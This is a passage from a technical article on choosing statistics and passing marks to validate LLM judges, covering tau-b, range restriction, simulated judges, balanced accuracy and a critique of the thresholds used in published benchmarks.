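|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| L5 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| L10 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

This range restriction also misleads people who study human raters. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* reports that a common reliability coefficient fell as the cognitive impairment in the rated health states got worse. The coefficient fell because the ratings varied less, not because the raters had become less consistent.

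A similar problem may explain a result in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which had GPT-4o mark models' answers to school tests from Japan. Across models, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics, but at about zero in Japanese. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of the Japanese results, where human-marked accuracy was near 25%. There were also only four open-ended questions, which alone is enough reason to distrust the figure.

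A developer can also widen the range of scores on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges with people on 300 samples, chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. The paper warns that this choice inflates the agreement.

For Pearson's r there is a simple correction. The variance that the two lists do not share is (1 − r) × V, where V is the variance of the judge's scores. If that amount is the same on a new benchmark, then

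new r = 1 − (1 − old r) × old V ÷ new V

For L1, r is 0.925 and V is 43.6 on the original items. On the more similar items, V is 13.6, so r falls to 0.76. The formula needs only the judge's own scores, but it fails if the new items are also harder to judge.

### Ties and coarse scales

Most judges give whole numbers on a short scale, which changes τ again. τ-b, the version that allows for ties, is

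τ-b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

where P is the number of pairs, T₁ the number tied in the first list and T₂ the number tied in the second. Suppose a judge gives one model's five outputs 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and another's 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Six of the ten pairs are concordant and none is discordant. The first list has two tied pairs and the second has three, so τ-b is 6 / √(8 × 7), or 0.80. The plain formula gives 0.6.

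If a judge gives every output the same score, every pair is tied and τ-b is undefined (0/0). Statistical software typically returns an error or a missing value. A script that skips missing values when it averages τ-b over prompts will leave out the prompts on which the judge made no distinctions. It is safer to count those prompts as zero and report how many there were.

τ-b does not undo the effect of rounding. Take two lists of normally distributed scores with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Before rounding, τ is 0.59. After rounding to whole numbers from 1 to 5, about 27% of pairs in each list are tied, the plain formula gives 0.47 and τ-b gives 0.65. So a τ-b of 0.65 on a five-point scale is no better than a τ of 0.59 on a fine one.

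Asking for finer scores may not help. When Landesberg grouped GPT-5's 0–100 scores into 20 bins, almost nothing changed, because GPT-5 already used only about 20 values. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that judges agreed most closely with people on the 0–5 scale. Some judges use only part of a short scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the problem of comparing a judge that uses all five points with one that only answers 3, 4 or 5.

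### Deriving a mark from the decision

Amram and colleagues' method applies to other tasks better than their passing mark does. A developer can follow five steps to simulate judges for their own task and see which statistic works.

1. **State the decision.** Choosing the better of two models and finding the worst outputs of one model need different abilities. *The reliability paradox* describes the same distinction in psychology, where an effect can appear in every replication and still be a poor way to rank individuals.
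2. **Estimate the noise.** Score a few dozen outputs repeatedly, at the temperature planned for real use, and take the standard deviation within each output. Yagubyan's 0.60 points on a 1–10 scale would be 0.27 on a 1–5 scale. This is a minimum, so repeat the exercise with reworded instructions. Zhu ran a judge twice on 20 answers in a pilot and got identical scores, which says nothing about its accuracy. Three wordings are too few, because in Zhu's simulations the estimated effect of wording varied from study to study by as much as its own average.
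3. **Choose plausible biases.** Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average, although their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points, equivalent to half a point on a 1–5 scale.
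4. **Simulate acceptable and unacceptable judges** with the real number of items, the real spread of scores and the real rounding.
5. **Compute each candidate statistic** many times, set its mark between the two groups, and keep the statistic that misclassifies the fewest judges.

The hard step is the fourth, because someone has to decide how bad is unacceptable. No statistic can settle that.

### A worked case with 60 items

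Suppose a developer wants a judge to pick out the summaries an editor should rewrite. The developer has 60 source texts, an old summariser, and a new one known to be a quarter of a point better on a 1–5 scale. The editor can label the new model's 60 summaries.

Suppose true quality has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.80. Seven-eighths of that variance comes from the source text and so affects both models' summaries. The editor's labels add noise with a variance of 0.20. Before rounding, each simulated judge's scores have a variance of 1, made up as follows.

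| Judge | Quality | Bias tied to the source text | Noise | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Text-biased | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Harsh | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.5 |

Like judges that overlook errors, the noisy and text-biased judges register only three-quarters of a difference in quality, so the quarter-point improvement raises their scores by only 0.19. The good judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.27 measured by rerunning, to allow for mistakes that repeat on every run.

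The scores are simple enough that the average and standard error of each statistic can be calculated from the probabilities of the 25 possible pairs of rounded scores, without random draws. Cross-model τ-b averages 0.56 for the good judge and 0.30 for the noisy one. The τ-b between judge and editor averages 0.65 for the good judge and 0.47 for both the noisy and the text-biased judges. The next table shows roughly how often each judge would pass.

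| Test | Good | Noisy | Text-biased | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t of at least 1.7 | 69% | 32% | 48% | 69% |
| Cross-model τ-b of at least 0.44 | 94% | 8% | 94% | 94% |
| Judge–editor τ-b of at least 0.57 | 90% | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Average error within 0.25 points | 99% | 95% | 95% | under 1% |

The t-test does badly, although 1.7 is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Cross-model τ-b is the best single test for noise and needs no labels, but it doesn't distinguish the text-biased judge from the good one. The text-biased judge is unacceptable for this decision because it would send the editor summaries of difficult texts rather than bad summaries. The developer should therefore pay for the labels and require both a judge–editor τ-b of at least 0.57 and a small average error. If the editor rewrites everything scored below 3, the average error matters as much as the order.

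If the developer only needed to decide which summariser is better, the text bias would cancel out and the harshness would not matter, so the developer would judge these four differently.

Both τ-b marks are far from 0.70, a mark the good judge would usually fail on either test. With 60 labels, each kind of mistake has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, which 200 labels would reduce to about one in a hundred.

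### Pass/fail judges

Many judges return only a pass or fail verdict, for example on whether an answer breaks a safety rule. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) covers how to choose between such judges when the aim is to compare how often different models break the rule. Its example from Meta has 1,000 labelled answers, 83 of them real violations.

| | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Safe answers flagged | Safe answers passed |
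|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because safe answers are so common. Judge A catches 76% of violations (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 14.5% of safe answers (its false positive rate). For Judge B the rates are 57% and 7.5%. Two statistics combine them:

Youden's J = true positive rate − false positive rate

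balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + share of safe answers passed) ÷ 2 = (J + 1) ÷ 2

Judge A has a J of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and Judge B has a J of 0.49 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Unlike accuracy, precision and Cohen's κ, these two statistics don't depend on how common violations are among the labelled answers. In Feng and colleagues' formula, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by J. If two models break the rule 5% and 15% of the time, the measured gap is 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B.

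Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is the better choice. I am less sure, because J measures how much of the gap remains but not how noisy the measured gap is, and Judge A's extra false alarms add variance. With 1,000 answers from each of those two models, the expected gap is nearly the same for both judges, at 3.4 standard errors for Judge A and 3.3 for Judge B. If the models break the rule 1% and 5% of the time, Judge B is slightly ahead, at 1.54 standard errors to 1.49. τ-b, which equals Pearson's r for two pass/fail lists, is also close for the two judges on the labelled answers, at 0.43 and 0.42.

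Balanced accuracy did best in Collot and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges. 75% of the time, it picked the judge that ranked five models most accurately, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, a common measure that ignores correctly passed answers. But they drew both error rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. For real candidates, which are closer together, the two error rates are worth reading separately. Balanced accuracy also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model, so it can't reveal favouritism.

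### Where published marks come from

Most published passing marks rest on convention.

| Source | Mark | What it measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amram and colleagues | τ of about 0.70 | One judge's scores for two models | Simulation of one task |
| *Diagnosing the Reliability* | Marginal reliability of 0.7 | Share of variance due to estimated quality | Convention in psychology |
| *MÖVE* | Krippendorff's α above 0.67 | Agreement among three judges | Convention |
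| *RECOM* | α of at least 0.80 | Agreement among three judges | Convention |
| *Rating Roulette* | α of 0.8 | One judge's agreement with itself | Convention |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide* | κ above 0.6 and agreement above 80% | Agreement with people | None given |
| Landesberg | Within-prompt r of about 0.4 | Agreement with reference scores | Usefulness for picking the best of four answers |

The choice of passing mark can decide whether a judge passes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found an α of 0.68 for factual correctness on question answering and 0.55 on summaries. The 0.68 passes at a mark of 0.67 but would fail at the 0.80 that *RECOM* (2026) uses in its study of answers to Reddit questions. Both papers measure agreement between judges, but the judges may all make the same mistake. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applies its mark to repeated runs of one judge,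 and Llama 3.1 reached only 0.265 on MT-Bench.

The two conditions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 80% agreement and a κ of 0.6, are partly redundant. When half of the labels are positive, they are equivalent. When judge and humans both call 90% of outputs acceptable, a κ of 0.6 requires about 93% agreement, so the 80% condition has no effect.

Landesberg instead bases the passing mark on the decision the judge will be used to make. By Landesberg's estimate, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 to capture a quarter of the possible gain from choosing among four answers, 0.42 to capture half and 0.76 to capture three-quarters. A developer can compare those gains with the cost of running the judge. The figures are rough (GPT-5 captured only 21% of the gain with a correlation of 0.27), and they apply to the set of answers Landesberg used. Arawjo's evalstats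 package has a similar rule, which treats a squared judge–human correlation of 0.4 as worthwhile and one below 0.2 as unusable.

### Judge's Verdict and the human range

A passing mark can also be based on how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges at NVIDIA on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three experts compared each answer with a correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge did the same twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time, and the study averaged its two scores.

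The first step kept judges whose scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, because a guide to correlation coefficients calls that "very strong". Thirty-six judges passed. The second step used Cohen's κ to catch judges that were consistently too harsh or too lenient. The experts' average κ with each other was 0.801. For each judge, the team computed

z = (judge's average κ with the experts − experts' average κ) ÷ standard deviation of the experts' κ values

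Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 27 judges in the top tier, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. They leave open whether those four are more reliable than people or just miss subtleties on which people reasonably disagree.

Comparing the judge's κ with the experts' κ has an advantage over using a fixed passing mark such as 0.70. When the items are more alike or one label is much more common, the experts' κ usually falls along with the judge's, so the comparison largely corrects for these effects.

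The execution is weaker. The standard deviation is estimated from only three κ values, because there were three experts, and the published z-scores imply that it was only about 0.02 to 0.03. Small differences therefore decide which judges pass. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a κ of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. The z-scores also don't match the stated human average of 0.801, because Llama 3.1 70B has a κ below it, at 0.798, but a z of +0.61. They fit an average nearer 0.78, which makes the test more lenient than the stated average suggests. Widening the z limit to 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, would have passed six more judges.

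Han and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that correlation alone is not enough. The 27 judges in the top tier are the 27 with the highest correlations, so a cut-off of 0.825 on Pearson's r would have produced the same list without κ. Every judge that the first step removed would also have failed the second. The three-point scale and the correct answers on hand probably left little room for a judge to be consistently harsh. Sunkavalli's essay markers had far more room, and correlation did not reveal differences of a fifth of the scale. Whether a developer needs κ or an average error as well as a correlation therefore depends on how much freedom the task gives the judge.

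### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Labels needed | Score scale | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the judge too noisy? | None, but two similar models | Numerical | Cross-model τ, or τ-b if scores tie |
| Does it respond to quality at all? | None, but one model known to be much better | Numerical | Paired t-test |
| Does it order one model's outputs correctly? | Human scores | Numerical | Judge-truth τ-b |
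| Are its scores right as well as its order? | Human scores, ideally from several people | Numerical or categories | Average error, and κ compared with the human range |
| Can it pick the best answer to a prompt? | Reference scores for several answers per prompt | Numerical | Share of the possible gain |
| Can it compare models' failure rates? | Correct labels for passes and failures | Pass/fail | Balanced accuracy, with both error rates |
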